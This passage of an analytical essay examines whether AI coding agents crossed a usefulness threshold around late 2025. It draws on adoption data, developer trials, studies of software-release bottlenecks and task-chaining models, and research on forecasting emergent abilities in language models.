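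Later figures are much higher but count different things. METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes to code) at about 4% in February 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found Claude's mark on 19.8% of public pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes, on 31 October 2026. Together these figures show growth, but not how fast or steady it was. Amplifying also reports that 21% of sampled pull requests had any agent's mark. Its daily averages show the other agents together opening about half as many pull requests as Claude Code, so the 19.8% and 21% are probably shares of different totals. Its count for Codex also relies on a different signal before November 2025, so a jump around that month could reflect the change of method, although Amplifying says that both signals show the same pattern.

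sanand0 (2026), in *The Return That Wasn't*, ran a direct test for a break in November. The study sampled 1,762 GitHub users and compared their commits from August to October with those from November to January. Only 6% showed a marked increase, meaning at least ten more commits and at least twice as many. The study then moved the supposed break to other months, using a panel of 180 users. A break in July gave an increase for 13.9% of users, one in November for 2.2%, and the study concludes that November was the weakest candidate of all. (By its own figures December was weaker still, at 1.7%.)

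The study design would probably have produced this pattern in any year. The panel consisted of people who made commits between May and October, so many were near a peak of activity and likely to slow down afterwards. The later the supposed break, the more of that slowdown falls after it. The percentages for November and December also represent only about four and three people, respectively. A smaller sample, chosen from people active in March and April, largely avoids the selection problem and still shows an increase for only 6.2% of people.

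That is reasonable evidence against the claim the study tested, that lapsed programmers returned to GitHub in large numbers, but it isn't much evidence about whether agents improved. A programmer who hands work to an agent may make the same number of commits as before, and the study excluded private code and newcomers. A quarter of its "after" period also came before the release of Opus 4.5.

The clearest sign of a sudden change comes from Epoch AI's study of a small and unusual group, 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three language models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up each person's estimated hours for each day.

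| Quarter | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to mid-June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with more than 24 estimated hours of work rose fivefold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, around the time Karpathy changed his habits. It had hardly changed in the previous quarter. The 24-hour cut-off exaggerates the increase, much as exact-match scoring exaggerated the jumps in earlier benchmarks. If the logarithms of the daily hours followed a bell curve, these percentages would mean that the typical day rose by about a third, from about 3.8 estimated hours to 5.0.

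A rise of a third in one quarter is still fast. But language models estimated the hours, and for a typical contribution the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. People who build a coding agent may also have changed how they use it sooner than most other users.

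### METR's trials with developers

Unlike commit counts, a randomised trial can show whether agents save time. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) reports results from a second trial, which began in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. If we treat them as 95% intervals and the two trials as independent, the returning developers' change between trials is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't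 explain it.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers another reason to decline.

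Withholding tasks like these hides part of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 14%. The first trial had some of this problem too. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

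METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are a lower limit. The re-analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* finds an overall time saving of about 6%, and reaches about 20% only with assumptions that its author chose to favour a large effect. Either way, the trial can't show when the change happened, because it combines work from before and after the new models arrived. A steady improvement since the first trial and a sudden one in December would look the same.

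### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is Willison's, that steady progress took agents past the threshold at which they became worth using. If so, use should rise sharply while measures of ability stay on trend, and agents should become worth using at different times for different people, as they would for the two offices in the earlier bookkeeping example. METR's horizons and the Epoch index fit the first prediction. Many projects had adopted agents by October, which fits the second, since their owners presumably found agents worth using before Karpathy did.

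Fowler's mention of Claude Code suggests that the model and the harness matured together. If so, Opus 4.5 should gain more from the harness than older models do. Testing this would require running both Opus 4.5 and an older model in an early version of Claude Code and in the December version. METR's comparison of harnesses covers only part of that test. Opus 4.5 showed no clear advantage in Claude Code over a simple loop, which counts against the explanation, at least for self-contained tasks without a user to answer questions.

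Karpathy felt that the models' intelligence had moved well ahead of the surrounding tools, integrations and ways of working. In Kremer's O-ring example, the last component to improve produced nearly half of the total gain. If harnesses had become good enough during 2025, an ordinary improvement in the model could have had an outsized effect in December, and programmers would naturally have credited the model. Distinguishing this from a steady trend that crossed a threshold would require testing the older model in the newer harness.

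The third possibility is that people started paying attention. Someone who tried Claude Opus 4, which had a horizon of 101 minutes, in May 2025 and then tried Opus 4.5 over Christmas would have seen the horizon triple, even if progress had been smooth in between. If so, reports of a jump should come mostly from people returning after a gap, while those who use agents every day should notice little. The Codex contributors don't fit this explanation, because they were already building a coding agent and their output still changed more in one quarter than in the one before.

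Spending also kept growing after the holidays, and customers seldom keep paying for something merely because they had time to try it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration needn't mean there was a sudden gain. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth rate increases.

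On balance, the evidence suggests that a steady trend crossed a threshold for many programmers within a few months, and that attention made the change look more abrupt than it was. It is still unknown whether the harness affected where that threshold lay.

### Robotaxis

A robotaxi's threshold is easier to see than a coding agent's, because the car either has a safety driver to take over or it doesn't. Suppose a ride costs $20 for the driver's wages and $15 for everything else. The cost stays at $35 while the software, sensors and maps improve, then drops to $15 once the whole system is safe enough to run without the driver.

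Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, began offering rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Rapid growth came more than three years later. Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 250,000 in April 2025. Removing the driver may have been necessary for this growth, but the delay suggests that it was not sufficient.

Permits explain some of the delay. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Both companies had removed the driver and had the same permission in the same city, but only Waymo grew. To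 expand, a company needed a permit and the ability to operate safely enough to keep it.

After that, most of the growth came from adding cars. Waymo had roughly 700 in the summer of 2024 and 1,500 by May 2025. Rides per week multiplied by 2.5 between August and April while the fleet roughly doubled, so rides per car rose by only about a sixth. If the technology crossed another threshold in those months, the evidence would have to be in other measures, such as how quickly Waymo could open in a new city or how many cars one remote assistant could support.

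## Why do large gains in one part of the work often fail to reach final output?

Waymo offered rides without a driver years before it carried many passengers, because growth also required permits and more cars. Coding agents have a similar limitation, since somebody still has to review the code, integrate it into the project and release it. If those stages stay slow, much faster coding may only slightly increase the amount of finished software.

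### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain reaches final output. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on who used its tools. It covers three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task, work alone and return a pull request.

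Developers often try a new tool just as they begin a burst of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had a similar commit history and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI privately. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's average before adoption. Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when initial experimentation is over.

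| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last column: about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The commit figure includes work by autonomous agents, but the release figure doesn't because these agents cannot issue releases. Without the agents' work, the gain in commits is 145%, still nearly five times the gain in releases. Adding the columns assumes that no tool changes the gain from another. The autocomplete figures also come from people who adopted it in 2022, three years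 before the agents arrived.

Each developer counts equally in these averages, however much code they write. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. When the four groups are weighted by their earlier activity, total commits rise by about 70% instead of 109%.

A burst of work is unlikely to explain the rest. Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI, and commits jumped after people adopted either one but soon fell back. The lasting gain was negligible for a paid GitHub subscription and 23% for Docker, a packaging tool that may save time. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of autocomplete at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The 95% interval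 runs from about 6% to 46%, so the result is compatible with 36% more commits, but also with many other estimates.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a much smaller effect on coding itself. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The many light users in its average may explain part of the difference. Delays in review or release can't explain it, because contributions come before those stages, so the size of the initial gain in coding is also in dispute.

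Releases might also rise less than commits for reasons other than a bottleneck. A team that releases on the first of every month will show no increase, however much AI adds to each version. Releases also take time to prepare, and the measured effect was still growing gradually over the 30 weeks. And because the method divides by earlier output, it excludes everyone who released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, including anyone who published software for the first time with an agent's help. The release estimate for interactive agents uses only about one in nine of the adopters behind the commit estimate. All three problems would make the study understate the gain in finished software.

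The study by Demirer and colleagues is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and at least one of them disclosed outside relationships that could be relevant. It covers only public projects, although a check against internal data suggests that the identified users of GitHub's autonomous agent use it mostly on such projects.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

The study treats software production as a series of layers, from lines of code to releases. Each layer combines the output of the one before it with human effort, using the constant-elasticity formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to whole economies. If the earlier layer's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this layer's output grows by a factor

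G = [θ·Aʳ + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier layer's output and human effort. The parameter θ measures how much the layer depends on the earlier one. From the current position, a 1% increase in the earlier layer's output raises this layer's output by θ%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated both numbers from autocomplete alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain in later layers must have come from the first. Agents help in several layers at once, so it is impossible to separate their direct help from the gains carried over from earlier layers. Starting from the observed 228% gain in lines, the researchers searched for the pair of values that best reproduced the five later gains. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25, which makes r equal to −3.

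The first step is then [0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the gain in commits, and so on.

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with autocomplete | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Predicted by the fitted formula | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

With these values, more code by itself soon adds almost no further releases. Even if A grows without limit, files rise by 59% and releases by 9.4%, hardly more than the 9.1% predicted for autocomplete. Interactive agents increased releases by 20%, so if the formula is right, they must also help people with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because files, commits and pull requests all rose much more with these agents than the formula predicts.

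Nearly all the evidence for such a low elasticity comes from the step between lines and files, where the gain drops from 228% to 51%. If the fit starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 reproduces the four remaining gains about as well as 0.25 does, and an elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling. Lines are also the most doubtful measure, since a tool can add lines without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion. But developers may still accept longer code than they would have typed.

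The calculation also holds human effort fixed in every later layer, though a developer who spends less time typing could spend more on reviewing. It uses the same θ and σ for every layer, though bundling lines into files is different work from preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues call the production function highly stylised and the result suggestive. The falling gains in the first table don't depend on these assumptions, so they are better evidence of a bottleneck than the figure of 0.25.

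### More apps but no more use

Releasing software doesn't by itself benefit anyone, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps had long been falling, reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

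Total use of new apps did not increase. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. From 2024 to 2025, the totals for Apple and Google were roughly stable, while Chrome's kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The added apps may be worse, or people may have only so much attention for new ones. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Better testing and design would help with worse apps, but not with limited attention.

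Demirer and colleagues also argue that the rising share of ignored apps rules out the possibility that people benefit by switching to apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. The data don't quite support this. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but new apps had at least doubled by April 2026, and an increase of more than half was enough for the number reaching ten ratings to grow. More apps may be finding a small audience even though a larger fraction find none.

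### One check for several steps

The coding study holds the organisation of work fixed and examines how much of a gain reaches final output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that the firm can reorganise. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also chain several AI steps, so that each passes its output straight to the next and a person checks only the last.

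The chain saves checking, but it fails if any step fails. If an attempt takes t minutes of a person's time and the steps succeed independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time per success is t divided by the product of the probabilities.

For example, an analyst might collect data, analyse it and write a report, with each step taking 30 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its output takes 12 minutes per attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or all three, and the analyst retries until an attempt succeeds. The table shows the expected minutes per report.

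| AI's success rate on each step | All by hand | AI, with a check after each step | AI, with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 120 | 444 |
| 40% | 90 | 90 | 188 |
| 50% | 90 | 72 | 96 |
| 60% | 90 | 60 | 56 |
| 70% | 90 | 51 | 35 |
| 80% | 90 | 45 | 23 |
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 16 |

Improving the AI's success rate from 30% to 40% saves no time, because the analyst still does as well by hand. Above 40%, each percentage point saves a little time, but the saving shrinks to about 1.1 minutes just below 58%. At 58%, the chain becomes the quicker method, and each further point saves about 3.2 minutes. The report takes 62 minutes with either method at 58%, so switching to the chain doesn't make output jump, but it does sharply increase the time saved by each further improvement.

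Demirer, Horton and colleagues give an example with a more abrupt change. One step is short but needs an expert and is hard for AI, while the other is long, simple and easy for AI. As general AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and its cost falls from 18 to about 12.6. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps in a chain under one less skilled worker, and the cost falls to 2 as quality reaches 1. By the example's formulas, a small improvement in AI saves about 34 times as much just above 0.77 as just below it.

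These results depend on how long the final check takes. If the analyst has to go back through all three steps, so that the check takes 36 minutes instead of 12, the chain takes 36/q³ minutes and separate checks take 36/q. The chain is then never quicker, and the second bend disappears. The results also require the person at the end to notice every failure. Someone who reads a fluent report may not see that the AI collected the wrong data two steps earlier.

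### Three tests of the chaining model

Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the model on 872 US occupations, which a government database divides into about 18,000 tasks. They counted a task as done by AI if people used Anthropic's Claude for it, and relied on other researchers' ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. The database doesn't give the order in which people do their tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order.

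Unbroken runs of AI tasks were longer and fewer than in almost all of 1,000 random reshufflings, which suggests that AI tasks tend to occur next to each other. Still, the average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task.

The second test was whether occupations use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered. Scattering was measured by merging each run of neighbouring suitable tasks into one unit, then dividing the number of units left by the original number of tasks. When the measure was 0.1 higher, the share of tasks done by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. However, the measure also counted tasks as suitable if AI could speed them up only with extra software, while the regression controlled only for tasks that AI could speed up without it. An occupation with many tasks that need extra software will score as less scattered simply because it has more suitable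 tasks. When the measure used the same narrow definition as the control, there was no clear relationship.

The last test is more convincing, because it compares similar tasks in different occupations. AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after. Whether AI did the tasks two places away made no difference, as expected under the model.

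A language model might well place similar tasks side by side, and if AI is good at one, it will usually be good at the other. Random reshuffling shows that GPT-5-mini's sequences aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that people work in that order. Ten other prompts gave similar results, though any two prompts agreed on the order of only about 80% of task pairs. The records of Claude's use don't show whether the output of one AI step went into the next unchecked. Demirer, Horton and colleagues make no claim about causes. All three tests compare occupations at one level of AI quality, so they can't show a firm switching to a longer chain as AI improves.

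### Why a firm may automate several tasks at once

Besides checking, a worker's limited time may also cause tasks to go over to AI together. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from Kremer's rule that the qualities of the tasks multiply, and add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others, which changes the return to automating the next one. They find that a firm may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

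Suppose, for example, that a job has three tasks. A worker does a task at quality 0.5 with a third of the week to spend on it, 0.55 with half the week, and 0.95 with the whole week, because some work needs long uninterrupted stretches. The machine does any task at quality m.

| Machine quality | No task automated | One automated | Two automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
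| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.238 |

The firm goes straight from automating no tasks to automating two when machine quality reaches about 0.36. A manager who tried automating a single task at a quality of 0.4 would see output fall slightly and might cancel the project, even though automating two would have raised output by more than a fifth. Testing a new model only in the old harness can hide a possible gain in the same way.

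The bundle depends on how quality responds to time. If quality were proportional to the time spent, the firm would automate one task at a machine quality of 0.15 and the second at 0.25. So multiplication alone doesn't produce a sudden change in adoption, and predicting one also requires knowing how much a worker gains from concentrating on fewer tasks.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that wages can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because the value of additional good work then depends on the tasks left to the worker. They conclude that indices that add up a job's exposure to AI task by task will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

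### What firms had to change

*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) used a survey of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants to study predictive analytics, an older form of AI that forecasts such things as demand or machine failures from data. Plants that used it were more productive, but only if they also had at least one of three complements: substantial investment in information technology, educated workers, or a production process designed for an efficient flow of work.

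Any one of these was enough, whereas a strict weakest-link rule would require a plant to have all three, so the result fits poorly with that rule. The three may partly substitute for one another, as when skilled staff make up for old computers. Comparing plants is also weaker evidence of complementarity than an experiment would be, because managers choose both the software and the complements, and well-run plants may tend to have all of them.

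Building such complements costs money before it earns any. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises. For example, a firm might have 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work, after which all 100 together make 115 units a year. Measured output falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output.

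Demirer, Horton and colleagues cite a 2025 study of US Census data by McElheran and colleagues, which found that adopting AI at first reduced productivity. This matches the first half of the curve, but an investment that never pays off would also begin with a loss. Establishing the second half would require showing that productivity later recovered, and that it recovered most in the firms that had reorganised.

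Demirer, Horton and colleagues say their chaining model helps explain the J-curve. The model explains why the benefits come late. It doesn't explain why productivity dips, because a firm in the model adopts AI only when that lowers its costs and pays nothing to switch between ways of working. Adding a switching cost would produce the dip. It would also delay the change, as the fixed cost of adoption did in the earlier five-component example.

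### Are the bottlenecks temporary?

An AI optimist can accept all this evidence and reply that the slow stages are the next ones to automate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang partly agree. They see the bottleneck moving to later stages as the tools improve, and expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work.

Their figures show the bottleneck moving to a later stage, but they do not yet show a larger share of the gain reaching release. With autocomplete, the gain in pull requests was about 30% as large as the gain in commits, and with interactive agents it was 60% as large. The gain in releases was 28% as large as the gain in commits with autocomplete and 19% as large with interactive agents. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents. That difference is about two standard errors, so it may well be real, but it came with a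 tripling of the gain in commits.

The study counts pull requests when developers open them, not when reviewers accept them, so review comes after the last stage at which agents had a large effect. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are getting more low-quality, AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. If so, one person's gain in coding slows down someone else's reviewing. A study that compares individual adopters with other individuals would miss most of that slowdown.

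The fitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much easing a late bottleneck could help, if its low elasticity is right. Doubling what people get done at the release stage would alone raise releases by 9%, as would unlimited code. Both together would raise them by 22%, so faster releasing helps more once code is plentiful.

Newer agents may already be loosening the bottleneck. The study covers only people who adopted their tool by December 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which fits what programmers said about those weeks. Demirer and colleagues don't report whether the gain in releases rose too. If the bottleneck is loosening, people who adopted agents in 2026 should show a larger gain in releases for the same gain in commits, and total use of new apps should start to rise. A further rise in commits or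 lines of code wouldn't show whether it is loosening.

A company could test this explanation more directly by giving an automated review tool to randomly chosen teams, some of which already use coding agents and some of which don't. If review limits releases, the tool should increase them more in the teams with agents. The company would also have to count faults found after release, because less thorough review would produce the same increase.

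## Can a threshold be identified before it is crossed?

A company can find a bottleneck in its current system by giving a review tool to randomly chosen teams. Predicting when a future system will pass a threshold is harder, because some of its components may not exist yet. Prediction is easiest when the forecaster knows every step of the task, how often each step fails and how quickly that rate is falling.

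### A favourable case

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step fails 10% of the time, and the failure rate halves every six months. By the chain formula, the system completes 12% of tasks at the start, 36% after six months, 60% after a year and 78% after 18 months. Anyone who knows the failure rate and how fast it halves can calculate that success will pass 50% after about nine months.

The table compares this forecast with three situations that the forecaster might not know about.

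| Failure rate per step | 20 steps, as assumed | Really 40 steps | 20 steps and a hidden component | 20 steps, errors all in the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 14% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 36% | 24% | 98% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 60% | 31% | 99% |

Miscounting the steps does limited harm. If the task really has 40 steps, success passes 50% one halving later, after about 15 months.

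A hidden component causes a larger forecasting error. Suppose the system also needs a record from a company database, and the connection works on only 40% of tasks. Success can never exceed 40%, however good the model becomes. When the failure rate per step is 5%, the system completes 14% of tasks, almost the same as the 13% for a 40-step task without the database. A forecaster who had expected 36% might conclude that the task was longer than it looked and postpone the predicted date by six months, but success would never reach 50% unless the connection improved. If someone repaired the connection when the failure rate per step was 1.25%, success would jump from 31% to 78% without any change in the model.

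In the last column, errors are perfectly correlated. The system initially gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its average failure rate per step is still 10%, but its success rate on complete tasks was already above 50% when the forecaster started. Real systems fall between this case and full independence, so a forecaster needs results from some complete tasks as well as single steps.

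The forecaster may also have the wrong threshold. If users need the system to complete 95% of tasks instead of 50%, the failure rate per step has to fall to about 0.26%, which takes 32 months instead of nine. Misjudging what users need can cause a much larger error than overlooking half the steps. Users may not know what they need either, especially if the system only becomes useful after they reorganise their work.

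### Forecasts for a single model

The finer scoring methods from the dispute over emergent abilities should make forecasting easier, since *Agentic Large Language Models* states that measures such as token probabilities improve predictably as models grow.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts of a model's performance on particular tasks are much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of its loss, which is its average error in predicting text. One reason is that instruction training and similar steps after the main training run can change performance substantially without changing the computation used in that run. The paper therefore estimates a boundary near the best performance that models reach with a given amount of computation, instead of predicting an individual model's score.

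Small models can also mislead developers about larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling formulas to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. With 64, the pattern was clear but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. About 8% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings could therefore conclude that an ability needs a large model when the small ones were just badly tuned.

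Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once their losses are equal, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer can therefore use a good loss forecast to predict which of two designs will be better at a larger size, but not what either will be able to do. They also cite work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Better scoring reduced this irregularity but did not remove it.

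According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took emergent abilities as evidence that forecasting was impossible. Snell, Wallace and colleagues made an early attempt to show otherwise in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one kind of task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated it to models that see only a few examples in the prompt.

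Suppose models start to solve a kind of problem at 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 3 billion after 1,000 examples, and at 9 billion after 100. If the pattern continues down to ten examples, which fit in a prompt, the ability should appear without fine-tuning at about 27 billion parameters.

The method requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it first. It can reveal that a weak model lacks only practice, but it can't show what the model would do with a tool or harness that nobody has built.

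### Warning signs inside a model

Another approach is to look for a part of the ability that forms before the rest. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this on induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next. Induction depends on an attention head, a part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to use. This head forms before induction does and selects the previous token.

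Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token mechanism appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training, and predicted almost perfectly which runs would learn induction first. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so in practice it detected the change as it was happening.

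Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to 20 new runs, ten with a different model width and less repetition in the text, and ten with a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them. But halving either the learning rate or the amount of text per step more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, because the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability in all the settings tested. The proportional rule also passed a test on five new runs.

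The false alarms are especially relevant to combined components because a component can be in place to do another job, even when the rest of the ability isn't developing. Howe designed another language in which the previous-token mechanism was useful for a different purpose, and trained ten models in conditions that prevented them from learning induction. The mechanism formed in all ten, so the warning was wrong every time. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour as well removed all ten false alarms.

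Howe's single-author study is careful but narrow, covering one ability in two-layer models. He published his predictions before running the tests, but in his own code repository rather than with an outside registry. He acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models usually have one training run and no deliberately blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

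### Abilities that appear in some runs and not others

All 30 of Howe's ordinary runs eventually learned induction, so he mainly had to predict when each run would learn it. In other experiments, two models of the same size, trained on the same data, differ in whether they learn an ability at all.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence correctly. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

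Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model. Later in training the saved versions are 1,000 steps apart, so a fast but continuous rise could look like a jump. The rise coincided with several attention heads learning patterns that work together. The task requires one head that attends to the previous token and another that copies, so the two are complements within a single model. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the learned patterns into the version saved just before the rise, most of the later performance appeared immediately.

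*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows how random variation between training runs can produce an apparent threshold. At each model size, 200 models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs that succeeded and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

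Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. The developer also has a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. In either case, the developer could not tell from the results that the underlying chance rises by the same amount each time.

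The study also found a real threshold at a smaller size than the apparent one. One-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. At three layers, a group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared, although most runs still failed. Models can therefore begin to succeed at a size well below the one at which they usually succeed.

Experimenters saw something similar in ordinary language models, the Qwen2.5 family, although they re-randomised only the last layers instead of training the models from scratch. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the multiple-choice format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better. Adding more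 exam questions to the data had much the same effect as using a larger model.

A forecast of this kind of ability should therefore give both the chance that a training run will succeed and how well a successful run will perform. In these experiments, the chance of success mostly rose with model size, so randomness may matter less for the largest models, but testing this by repeating their training runs would be very expensive.

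### Forecasts for whole systems

Forecasters have more to measure in a system made of several components, but they can also be wrong in more ways. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to results from their experiment with teams of agents. In cross-validation, which tests a formula on results left out of the fit, it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. Yet it correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based only on the model's capability.

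Both figures can be right, because choosing the best arrangement only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose a formula predicts 45% for a single agent and 50% for a team on each of two benchmarks. The true rates are 20% and 30% on one benchmark, and 70% and 80% on the other. Every prediction is off by at least 20 points, but the formula correctly chooses the team both times.

The 87% figure comes from testing the formula on benchmarks and models whose other results had been used to fit it. The formula also takes the single agent's success rate as an input. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely. Most of its 20 parameters add little to those predictions, since a version with four explains 36% of the variation.

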